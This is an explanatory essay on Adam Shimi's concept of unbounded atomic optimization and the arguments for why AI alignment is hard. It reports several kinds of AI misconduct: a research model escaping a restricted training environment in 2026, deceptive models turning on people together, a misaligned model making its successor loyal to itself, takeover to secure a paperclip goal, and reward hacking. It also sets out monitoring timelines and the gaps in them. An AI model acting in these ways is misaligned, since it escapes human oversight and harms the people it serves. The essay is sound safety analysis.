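# Unbounded Atomic Optimization: Adam Shimi's account of what makes AI alignment hard

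## The 2022 post and its three terms

Unbounded atomic optimization (UAO, pronounced "wow") is a concept from AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems, including very capable ones, to do what people want. It refers to a change to the world whose eventual size nobody knows and which nobody can stop in practice once it starts. Adam Shimi proposed it on 29 July 2022 in *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*, a post for the London startup Conjecture, to describe what many different accounts of AI catastrophe have in common.

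Shimi's post starts from the puzzle that alignment researchers shared many assumptions even though they disagreed in public about almost everything, including whether each other's work had any value. The Alignment Forum, the website where most of them published, had recently hosted a series of debates, and Nate Soares had just explained there why hardly any current research seemed to tackle the real problem. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing one of the debates, warned that both participants assumed so much about future AI that most readers would probably think they were crazy. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, told Shimi about a conversation with a colleague, Evan Hubinger. The two would rank the good proposals very differently, but they expected to agree on which proposals had any hope at all. Their test was whether a proposal contained some actual model of how it would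 stop AI from wiping out humanity.

Shimi saw the same thing in the researchers' favourite disaster scenarios. The best known is FOOM, in which an AI improves itself so fast that nobody can react. The name goes back to a 2008 debate between Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Hubinger had each described scenarios that look quite different and do not need such speed. The scenarios contradict one another in places but still point to the same problem, which made Shimi suspect that much of it does not depend on the disputed details.

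Shimi was in a good position to look for common ground. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had launched Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company, in April 2022. Its launch announcement (Conjecture, 2022) listed research directions that included mapping different approaches to alignment and translating between them. Shimi, until then an independent researcher, was also to manage a group of outside researchers at the company.

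A proxy is a stated goal that stands in for what people want, as an exam mark stands in for learning. Pursuing a slightly wrong proxy with modest effort does modest damage, such as students cramming for exams. UAO is about the effort, and the proxy determines where that effort goes.

### Optimization

Shimi defines optimization as pushing the world towards a given set of states, the target set. Builders who turn a heap of bricks into a house are optimizing in this sense. Programmers also use the word for a search algorithm running inside a computer, but such a search matters to Shimi only as part of a larger process that changes physical things. The definition also covers goals such as "as much money as possible", because Shimi assumes that the world has finitely many states. Some of those states must therefore score highest, and they make up the target set.

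Shimi adapted this definition from a stricter one in Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Flint imagines sealing a building crew in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone comes in at night and knocks out a few walls, the crew rebuilds them the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house on the blueprint. A ball in a valley is a simpler example, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever one places it. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. Neither does a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had raised as a case that some definitions wrongly count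 as an optimizer. The cap keeps water in, but nothing brings back a molecule that gets out.

Shimi drops most of this, keeping only a push and a target. Robustness returns only as one of the demands that make a push harder. As a result, "pushing the world towards a set of states" gives no clear reason to exclude the bottle cap, or one lucky shove that pockets a billiard ball. The simplification is also useful, because somebody supplies the target, whereas in Flint's scheme one finds it by watching where a system tends to go. One can then ask what happens when somebody supplies the wrong target, and a large part of alignment is about that question.

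Shimi also differs from Flint in making resistance to interruption a separate term, "atomic", and this difference matters more for Shimi's later argument. In Flint's vocabulary, an attempt to switch a machine off is a disturbance like any other, and a system with enough robustness of the right kind would continue despite it. Flint's definition therefore already includes some resistance to interruption, but only some. Flint points out that a robot whose job is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley can lift it over barriers that would defeat gravity, but a cut wire or a single flipped bit in its memory may disable the robot. Shimi credits conversations with Flint for the realization that the account needed a separate term.

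How much optimization does a task take? Shimi gives five factors and says that the list is incomplete. Another of Flint's examples, a robot moving a vase, will do to illustrate them:

- **Smaller target set.** Putting the vase on one particular coaster takes more than putting it anywhere on the table.
- **More distant target set.** Fetching the vase from another city takes more than fetching it from the next shelf.
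- **Stronger guarantees.** It costs extra if the owner wants near certainty that the vase will arrive.
- **Robustness.** It costs extra again if the vase must still be standing there in ten years, in a house with a cat.
- **Finer states.** A more detailed description of the world may raise the cost, for instance if it now matters which side of the vase faces the window.

Flint's "robustness" is about reaching the target despite disturbances. This makes it closer to Shimi's "guarantees" than to Shimi's "robustness", which is about staying at the target.

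Shimi calls the amount of optimization "an underdefined quantity", something like the effort, work or force that goes into the push. That is candid, and the best-known attempt at a proper definition shows how far there is to go. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference and counting those at least as good as the one achieved. The optimization power, in bits, is then

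log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Hitting a target that contains 1 in every 1,024 possible states takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimization, and each further bit halves the target. A one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits, according to *Optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong.

The formula measures only one item on Shimi's list, the size of the target. If the coaster accounts for 1 in 1,024 of the places where the vase could stand, the robot scores 10 bits whether the vase started on the next shelf or in another city, and whether it stays put for ten years or falls off a second later. Describing the states in more detail doesn't change the score by itself. If every state is split into a hundred more detailed ones, the target and the total both grow a hundredfold, so their ratio stays the same. The score rises only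 if the owner is particular about the new details, which makes the target a smaller share of the total.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) sets out a variant that averages the score over everything an action might lead to. Guarantees count for slightly more in this variant, but the effect is still small. If success is worth 10 bits and failure counts as the worst outcome, worth 0 bits, a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores 9.99 bits on average. One that succeeds 99.99% of the time scores 9.999, even though it fails a tenth as often and may have been vastly harder to build.

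One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that climbing a single hill seems easier than finding the highest peak among many, even when the two summits are equally rare. A reply, evidently Yudkowsky's own, described this as "trying to measure how much effort something takes", which was not the purpose of Yudkowsky's formula but is what Shimi has in mind.

Later revisions have not solved the problem. Replacing the count of outcomes with the probability of doing as well by default helps account for distance. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one in the desert should earn more bits. The commenter also noted that somebody has to work out the default probabilities first, which is most of the original problem. Other variants try to account for how much better one outcome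 is than another. In one of them, adding an imaginary, terrible outcome that never occurs can make the score arbitrarily low. In another, doubling all the numbers that express an agent's preferences doubles the score, although the preferences themselves haven't changed.

A rough ordering is probably enough for much of Shimi's argument. Even without units, we can say that keeping a vase in place for ten years takes more optimization than keeping it there for a second. But we can't state how much optimization a particular safeguard will withstand.

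### Unbounded

"Unbounded" means finite but without a known limit. Mathematicians usually call a quantity unbounded when it exceeds every limit one might name. Shimi's sense is weaker and concerns what people know. (It has to be weaker. If the world has N possible states, even a perfect hit on the single best one scores only log₂ N bits.)

People, institutions, animals and economies all optimize the world today, and all of them run into limits fairly soon. Shimi remarks that even kings and emperors with supposedly absolute power could not escape death or impose their will for thousands of years, and most could not get better dental care than a pauper. The stock example of unbounded optimization is an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Manipulation is a less fanciful example. People are decent at persuading each other, within limits that others have learned to live with.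 If a machine could put arbitrarily large amounts of optimization into persuasion, nobody could be sure that any belief would hold out against it.

Shimi illustrates the consequence with buttresses, the masses of masonry that prop up a wall against sideways thrust. A builder sizes a buttress for a reasonable range of thrusts, and a safeguard designed for a reasonable range of effort has the same limitation. Against unbounded optimization, Shimi concludes, "no amount of buttresses is enough". That goes further than the definition allows. If the thrust is finite, some number of buttresses would hold, but nobody knows the number, so nobody can certify in advance that the wall will stand. This is still bad news, but it leaves more to do than Shimi's conclusion does, since discovering the limit or imposing one would help.

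### Atomic

Shimi took "atomic" from distributed computing, where many programs run at once and share data. An operation there is atomic if other processes can observe it only before it starts or after it finishes, never half done. The LibreTexts chapter *Atomicity* explains this with a bank transfer of 10 dollars from an account holding 300 to one holding 100. The computer has to subtract 10 from the first balance and add 10 to the second. If the power fails between those steps, or another program adds up the balances at that moment, 10 dollars are missing. Programmers therefore arrange the steps so that they look like a single step from outside.

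Shimi uses "atomic" "analogously", for a process that is "uninterruptible in practice". Stopping it may be physically possible, but only at enormous expense or by solving some hard problem, such as getting many parties to agree. The two senses overlap in that an outsider can work only with what comes before and after the process, and has no usable moment during it.

Otherwise, the two senses of "atomic" differ. An atomic bank transfer can stop midway. The definition in LibreTexts lets an atomic action abort if it leaves everything as though it had never begun, and this is a large part of why programmers want the property. A process that is atomic in Shimi's sense has no such rollback. It also need not be hidden. A whole population might follow every step as an AI-run economy drifts toward a terrible outcome and still fail to stop it. Unlike the atomicity of a transfer, Shimi's property comes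 in degrees, since it depends on how great a burden stopping would be and who would bear it. Speed, opacity and failures of coordination can all increase that burden.

"Unbounded" and "atomic" describe separate properties. A demolition charge is atomic because no one can interrupt it once the fuse has burned down, but engineers know roughly how big the blast will be and clear the street. Technology as a whole is unbounded because it has no known limit, but much of it has spread slowly enough for people to notice the damage and change course. With UAO, people can neither prepare for harm of a known size nor correct course partway through.

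A reader commented on the Alignment Forum copy of Shimi's post that the concept was useful but the word "atomic" was a hindrance. People only ask what it means, the reader wrote, and the answer is "uninterruptible", so the reader suggested saying "unbounded, uninterruptible optimization" instead. The reader is right, because "uninterruptible" avoids two misunderstandings. Computer scientists will expect an atomic process to have the clean abort that Shimi's lacks, and most other people will think of something very small.

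## Why optimization might become unlimited and impossible to stop

Shimi briefly argues that we should expect optimization without a known limit, because people keep getting better at reshaping the world, AI is an especially powerful way of doing it, and nobody knows where the improvement will end. Shimi adds that a new way of thinking about a problem can bring a huge gain, so past rates of progress don't limit future ones either.

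This shows that technology as a whole has no known limit, but it is less clear whether the same is true of a single system. A company's AI runs on a number of chips that the owner can count. The limit on what the system can do becomes unknown only if the system can get more chips or make much better use of the ones it has. One difference between the disaster scenarios is how easily an AI could do either.

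### Speed, opacity and coordination

Atomicity needs more argument, and Shimi gives three causes for it.

One reason is machine speed. Computers do many things far faster than people, so everyone has an incentive to hand work over to them. Once most of a process is automated, the person who checks each step becomes the slowest part of it, and if the system seems to work well, its owner is tempted to drop the check. A process can therefore become too fast to interrupt partly because its owner removed the step at which a person could have intervened.

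Another cause is that nobody understands the systems. Developers can get impressive results from machine learning without knowing how a model produces them, and finding out takes time and money that a competitor may prefer to spend on a stronger model. The problem remained in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based safety arguments before any major training run continues. OpenAI conceded that it is hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

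The last cause is failure to coordinate. Sometimes stopping a process requires an economy-wide decision, or an agreement among all developers not to use a certain kind of model. Anyone who continues while the others stop can expect to get all the benefits if they survive, so everyone has a reason to continue.

These obstacles call for different remedies. An automatic cut-off helps against speed, but it is no use if nobody can tell when to trigger it. Better tools for reading a model's internals would help people recognize the danger, but not if ten companies all see it and keep going. A treaty might restrain the companies without slowing a runaway process inside one laboratory. Any one of these obstacles can make a process atomic, so people who want to keep it stoppable have to overcome them all.

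The remedies can also interfere with each other. If people use AI to monitor AI that is too fast for them, somebody has to understand the monitoring AI. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) raises this problem for AI systems that seek influence. Once such systems can outthink people, the defences against them have to be automated too, and those defences may start seeking influence themselves.

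### Which obstacle each scenario depends on

FOOM depends on speed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, explains it by comparing two investors. The first puts a fixed sum into a bond and collects a steady return, so the gains after time t are y = mt. The second reinvests every return, so the gains grow in proportion to what is already there:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt).

An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is like the second investor. Yudkowsky expects this kind of self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate out of control, because improvement slow enough for people to follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Gaining more hardware could cause a further sudden jump. A successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, while the brains of human ancestors took five million years to grow about fivefold.

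The equation does not fully support this claim. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ m, so a system with m = 0.69 per hour doubles every hour, and one with m = 0.69 per year doubles every year. A commenter pointed out that the formula doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow growth, and that the argument needs an estimate of m. Yudkowsky gives no estimate and doubts that any model could predict the course of a takeoff numerically.

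The other scenarios that Shimi cites don't require such speed. In the first half of *What failure looks like*, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure. Police forces, for example, lower the number of complaints by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People correct such problems until the corrections become too complicated for them. Some states may slow this process, but they fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

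Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, tells a similar story about companies. Firms adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that refuse lose business. The automated firms trade more and more with each other, and countries that regulate them strictly lose out to countries that don't. By the time people agree that the firms are working against them, they depend on the firms for basic needs, and governments see no way to shut them down short of civil war. Stopping one company or one AI doesn't stop the process, which Critch compares to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Critch also tells a version that takes a year or two and is driven by the same competition, which is good evidence that speed isn't essential to the story.

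Shimi also attributes the atomicity of Hubinger's scenario to the difficulty of coordinating, but that explanation fits less well here. Hubinger expects that training the first advanced AI will cost far more than running it, so most organizations will license or copy it instead of building their own. The AIs in use would then be much alike. If the first one deceives its developers and they miss it, the rest will probably be deceptive too, and they could all turn on people at once, with no smaller failure beforehand as a warning. People would struggle to coordinate a response to that. But even governments that coordinated very well would have had no reason to act earlier, so the main obstacle is that nobody understood the first system.

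The later scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) more clearly resembles Critch's. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and about 70% is consumer spending, which people mostly finance by working. If AI does the work, people lose that leverage. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. People might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it, because the pressures in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.

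In this scenario, the process gradually becomes atomic. Voters and workers could stop it early on, when it does little harm and looks like prosperity, but they lose the means to stop it as the harm grows. Shimi explains "atomic" as "as in one step", which describes the end of such a process better than its beginning.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, so Jedlička thinks it implausible that society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. The criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and give reasons why it might fail. But it shows that the claim of atomicity here is a forecast about politics, and the history of how societies have resisted or redirected technologies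 is evidence about it.

### Is UAO more probable than any one scenario?

Shimi often met people who dismissed AI risk because they found FOOM far-fetched, but came to accept the risk after hearing a story like Critch's. Shimi concludes more generally that if many scenarios lead to UAO, then UAO is at least as probable as any one of them, and each new scenario strengthens the case.

Shimi is right that the chance of at least one scenario happening can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. For three scenarios with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 10%, the chance of at least one is 10% if they overlap as much as possible, about 23% if they are independent (1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9), and 25% if no two can happen together.

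The inference works only if every scenario involves UAO. If people could have stopped the process in half of the futures that fit one of the 10% scenarios, that scenario supports only a 5% probability of UAO. New scenarios also add less than they seem to when they share an assumption. If all three require AI systems to keep pursuing a wrong goal despite their developers' best efforts, and the chance of this is 12%, the total can't exceed 12%, no matter how many more scenarios with the same requirement are added.

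Another reason UAO comes out as more probable than the stories is that it is a weaker claim. Each story includes a terrible ending, whereas UAO leaves open what the process is aiming at, so an unstoppable push towards a target that people would be happy with would also count. The calculation therefore gives a probability of UAO, and a probability of catastrophe would require further conditions on the goal.

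### The objection from gradual progress

Shimi admits that UAO assumes a hard problem. AI might improve slowly enough from one version to the next for people to adapt, in which case optimization would not be atomic. Shimi says such hopes look "more like wishful thinking than arguments".

The month before Shimi's account, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replied to Yudkowsky's claim that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano agrees, but thinks people can learn something from experiments and failures before then. In his view, AI that can improve itself a little will come before AI that can improve itself a lot, and AI systems will speed up alignment research as well as research on more powerful AI. He adds that developers train their models continuously as the models get smarter, so they never face one giant leap from a weak system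 to a very strong one.

Christiano is still quite pessimistic. He thinks a catastrophe might well look like a sudden coup. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so their failures won't force them to solve it in time. And an agreement not to build powerful AI would need international cooperation of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions but doesn't make the science much harder. Gradual progress therefore weakens the argument for atomicity based on speed, and probably the one based on opacity, but has much less effect on the one based on coordination.

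Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, one of Conjecture's founders, argued about this in December 2022. Christiano expected that researchers could study the main failures in the laboratory beforehand, including "reward hacking", in which an AI scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. Alfour doubted that the lessons would carry over to real use. For example, a model that can take notes on the internet may keep information where tools for reading its internals can't find it.

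They also disagreed about how people would react to warnings. Christiano thought alarming evidence would persuade the leading companies to slow down, typically by one or two years in the futures that end badly, or by three to six months if the risks were significant but subtle. Alfour expected that laboratory results wouldn't convince people, and that an AI wouldn't misbehave in the real world until it thought it could win. If so, the small failures that people are supposed to learn from may never happen.

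Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but argues that developers haven't yet faced the hard parts of alignment. People can still check what models do by reading it, but this will stop working when models do things too complex to follow. By late 2025, developers had also done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gaining money and influence helps a model score well. Two years earlier, Hubinger had put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20–25%, and it was still Hubinger's greatest worry.

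One reader replied that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, just as engineers learn from a fallen bridge. Each new model is only slightly smarter than the last, so each aligned model can help align the next. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, and that no single new model was likely to be able to take over the world. But he worried that a misaligned model could be dangerous without that ability, because developers will probably use each model to help design its successor, and a misaligned one could quietly make the successor loyal to itself.

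This is a better answer to the objection than Shimi's. A bridge that falls down doesn't help design the next one. Small steps help only if people find the mistakes at each step, so the dispute depends on whether they can keep checking models that are becoming smarter than they are. Hubinger also argued that the gap between successive models is growing because progress is exponential, but this argument is weaker. Another commenter noted that progress looks linear on some common scales, such as chatbot rankings.

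### Attempts to stop AI in 2026

OpenAI has since paused its own training twice. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It paused training again in September, after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on the 20th. The company's kill switch had failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

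In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new safeguards. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. Under the procedures that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August, automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the run if they can't. That can take up to an hour, twelve times as long as the five minutes in Yudkowsky's example. An hour is still quick enough for much of what today's models do, provided the monitors detect the problem.

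The pauses are also evidence that a company can pause its own work despite competition, but persuading rivals to join may be harder. In August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped work altogether. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears* (2026) noted that agreement might be difficult.

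When companies can't agree, a government could force a developer to withdraw a model. This needs no treaty, but it works only on companies under that government's authority. It also wouldn't work on an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download and run, because the developer can't recall the copies. Large-scale use would still need data centres, which somebody can switch off, but far more people would have to agree to do so.

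### Persuasion by trial and error

Shimi gives manipulation as an example of optimization that might have no known limit, and Christiano's *What failure looks like* gives a reason to expect machines to get better at it. A system meant to win Bob's vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep those that work, because the result is quick to measure. A system can't use trial and error in the same way to learn how to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. AI could therefore improve faster at persuading people than at helping them judge what they are told.

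It is unclear how far the improvement would go, and persuasion could be unbounded without being atomic. Bob can stop talking to a chatbot that openly argues for Alice. A chatbot that slipped the same arguments into conversations about other things would be harder to interrupt, because Bob wouldn't know it was trying to persuade him.

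## What else must hold for the outcome to be catastrophic

UAO is harmless if people are happy with its target. In the 2022 post for Conjecture, Shimi therefore asks what else must be true of the goal for UAO to be catastrophic. Shimi considers two kinds of proxy, which are modest goals such as "make me rich" and scores that a system must maximize.

### Modest goals

One of Shimi's examples of a modest goal is to produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the number produced at the time. This doesn't require taking over the planet. Shimi still thinks such a goal is dangerous under UAO if it is loosely specified and whoever has it insists on a reliable and lasting result.

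A goal is loose if its target set contains far more states than the owner has in mind. If "make me rich" means a ten-digit bank balance, the target set includes states in which the owner is dead, and states in which computers cover the Earth but still keep track of the account.

A target this large is easy to reach, so any further optimization goes into making success certain and permanent. The most secure way to succeed may be to rebuild the world around paperclip production, so that people can no longer interfere. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency for agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as resources and security. Shimi relates it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that even an AI whose only goal was to give itself reward would have a reason to seize resources, to protect its supply of reward.

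An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose a system can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Chance of 20 billion paperclips |
|---|---|
| Order from existing factories | 0.95 |
| Build spare factories and stockpile steel | 0.99 |
| Take control of the power grid, the steel industry and anyone who might interfere | 0.999 |

All three plans qualify if the owner demands a 90% chance of success, but only the takeover qualifies at 99.5%, even though nobody asked for one and the system has no interest in power for its own sake. Lowering the demand to 90% allows the system to choose the ordinary plan, but it could still choose the takeover, so the owner would also need it to prefer plans that change little.

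The takeover looks even better if the result has to last. Suppose the figures are the chances of getting through a single year, and the years are independent. The chance of getting through a century is then about 37% with spare factories (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 90% with the takeover (0.999¹⁰⁰).

This argument assumes that taking control makes the system more likely to achieve its goal. That could be false if some harmless plan is just as reliable, or if people fight back. If they have a 5% chance of defeating the takeover, and the system makes no paperclips when it loses, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.949. That is slightly worse than ordering from existing factories. With these numbers, the takeover is the most reliable plan only if its chance of defeat is below about 0.9%. A modest goal therefore gives a system a reason to seize control mainly when people have almost no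 hope of stopping it, so atomicity contributes to the motive for a takeover as well as to the danger.

### Scores to maximize

A utility function gives every state of the world a number, and a system that maximizes it looks for the state with the highest number. Shimi's best guess is that this leads to catastrophe under UAO if the function meets two conditions:

- **Beyond the goal.** The states that people picture when they choose the function score far below the maximum.
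- **Terrible upper set.** There is a threshold t that the system can physically reach, and every state that scores t or more is terrible.

Someone who asks an AI to maximize money pictures a large fortune, but getting the highest score might require turning the universe into computers that store one enormous number.

The terrible upper set makes the other condition nearly redundant. If every state that scores at least t is terrible, then any state people want must score less than t, and so less than the maximum. The other condition adds only that it scores far less, which the conclusion doesn't require. If the wanted world scores 99, t is 100 and the maximum is 101, a perfect maximizer still ends up somewhere terrible. A wide gap between the wanted world and t would help, since people would have more room to stop the process.

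The system also doesn't need limitless optimization, only enough to reach t. An unknown limit is dangerous because nobody can be sure the system will fall short of t. Atomicity matters because, if the process weren't atomic, people could stop it below t, provided they could see the score rising and had some idea where t was.

The argument still holds if a few states above t are pleasant, as long as the system settles on a terrible one. Shimi leaves open the harder question of whether real utility functions have a terrible upper set at all. It is plausible that the one for paperclips does, because beyond some number, paperclips and people compete for the same matter.

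### When a proxy backfires

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Several researchers have tried to work out when this is true and how bad it gets.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, in which people care about more things than the machine's goal mentions. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the resource limit is that their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the goal they give the system.

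Suppose, using invented numbers, that nothing can fall below zero and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. As the system improves the proxy, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

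Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, everything the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. As long as diversity is above its minimum, the recommendation system can cut it a little and spend the resources on revenue. They also prove that true utility eventually falls below any given level under two conditions. A world pushed far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected thing must be able to get bad enough to bring utility that low. The recommendation system with a floor of zero doesn't meet the second condition, so the damage stops at 14.1.

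In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that this theorem doesn't show that pursuing a proxy makes things worse in any actual case, since the floors may be high enough to prevent it. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, and can have any non-negative combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. That is worse than starting at x = y = 3, with a total of 6, but better than starting at x = y = 2, with a total of 4. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can backfire in that case too.

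Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if the proxy leaves out something that is currently above its minimum, and if every feasible world with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, the world that starts at 3 and 3 meets the condition and the one that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't. Actual Balance is easier to believe than the original assumption, and it requires only a ranking of worlds, not an exact measure of their value. But its conclusion is weaker, because even a slightly duller recommendation feed counts as worse than now, whereas Shimi's upper set contains only terrible worlds. The result also doesn't establish how soon the harm arrives, only that it does in the long run.

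Both theorems assume that the proxy stays fixed and that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm is no longer guaranteed when a person can switch the machine off or give it a new proxy at regular intervals. If the machine also wastes no resources, and the person always picks the things that matter most at that moment, every step brings an improvement until too many things matter equally. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough compared with how often the person checks. Suppose, in invented units, that a change of up to 1 is safe. A machine that changes the world by 0.1 a day then needs a check every ten days, and one that changes it by 100 a day needs a check about every 14 minutes.

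That is the closest this literature comes to a mathematical account of atomicity, and it supports Shimi's decision to make it a separate term. The same machine with the same flawed proxy does good or harm depending on whether people can correct it in time. However, Neth points out that the method assumes people can measure everything they care about, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding strategy is to stop whenever things start getting worse, but people still have to notice the decline, which may come late or have some other cause.

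Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, treat the problem statistically. Training favours models with high scores, and a model's score is its real value plus an error. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, the top scorer among a billion candidates, rather than a thousand, will probably be very good. If extreme errors are more common, it probably just has a huge error. Drawing on earlier theorems, Maier and colleagues distinguish three cases. More selection keeps helping in the benign case and becomes useless in the weak case. In the strong case, it makes the average result worse, in some versions without limit.

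They argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody can write down the real goal mathematically. They consider the strong case a plausible default for general-purpose AI and conclude that developers need to limit optimization. But the theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions, and not knowing which case applies is not evidence for the worst one. They also use "optimization" to mean selecting a model during training, whereas Shimi means a push on the physical world. To connect the two, they have to assume that harder training produces systems that seek resources and resist correction.

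The proposed remedy is to stop training early, with a safety margin, or to use a smaller model. But nobody can tell whether the margin is wide enough without knowing the point at which the proxy starts to backfire.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a badly chosen goal are harmless, and they try to explain when the results would be catastrophic. A robot with an untrained, random controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe, while a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal may rearrange the whole world. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

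They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes ends up below the threshold. The designers can avoid this only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Of the formal results, this is the closest to Shimi's argument, because it concerns catastrophe and identifies capability as the cause. It also assumes that nobody replaces the goal along the way.

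### Breaking the argument

Shimi suggests several ways to attack both arguments. Developers could choose better proxies. Researchers could ask whether realistic proxies have the dangerous properties, or work out in more detail how a real system would optimize. They could also drop some of the conditions on the proxy to see whether a stronger argument holds without them. For modest goals, Shimi also asks how strong the incentive to seize control is. This question deserves the most attention because, in the paperclip example, a 1% chance of defeat removes the incentive.

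Unboundedness needs its own remedies, and Shimi had listed three the month before in Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*: find a solution that works however strong the optimization is, find a real limit that is low enough to be useful, or enforce one. Computer scientists have experience with the unlimited case, for example in designing networks that work however long a message takes to arrive. Cryptographers, by contrast, usually assume a limit on an attacker's computing power. Shimi calls it "not an argument, just a wish" to assume a limit merely because it makes a proof possible.

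A quantilizer is one way to enforce a limit inside the AI. It starts with a baseline set of plans, such as those a person might come up with, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. Choosing from the top tenth applies about 3.3 bits of optimization, measured by how small a target the system hits.

The selection makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline. Provided that costs are never negative, this gives

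expected cost ≤ (baseline expected cost) ÷ q.

If the baseline cost is 0.01 and q is 0.1, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. If people would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000. This holds even if the disastrous plan scores highest on the proxy and nobody knows which plan it is.

The guarantee depends on a safe baseline, and it weakens as q shrinks. A developer who trusts the proxy only in familiar situations should keep q large, but that makes the system less useful and gives the developer a reason to remove the limit. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee, because ten in a row with q = 0.1 could make a particular disastrous sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the baseline. A quantilizer might also build a successor that has no such limit.

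Conjecture chose to enforce a limit through the design of the whole system. In February 2023 it announced Cognitive Emulation, a plan for "predictably boundable systems" that would reason roughly as people do. Developers would build them from simpler parts they understood and keep track of any parts they didn't. The systems would stay within the human range of ability, where existing laws and institutions have some chance of working. Conjecture admitted that this was a slower route to powerful AI and that a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster.

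One commenter doubted that people know how to build safe systems even out of humans, given how companies and economies behave. This objection is particularly serious for UAO because the unstoppable process in Critch's story of automated firms arises from many companies interacting, so limiting each system wouldn't necessarily limit them all together. A million fast copies of a system with human abilities could also do far more than one human.

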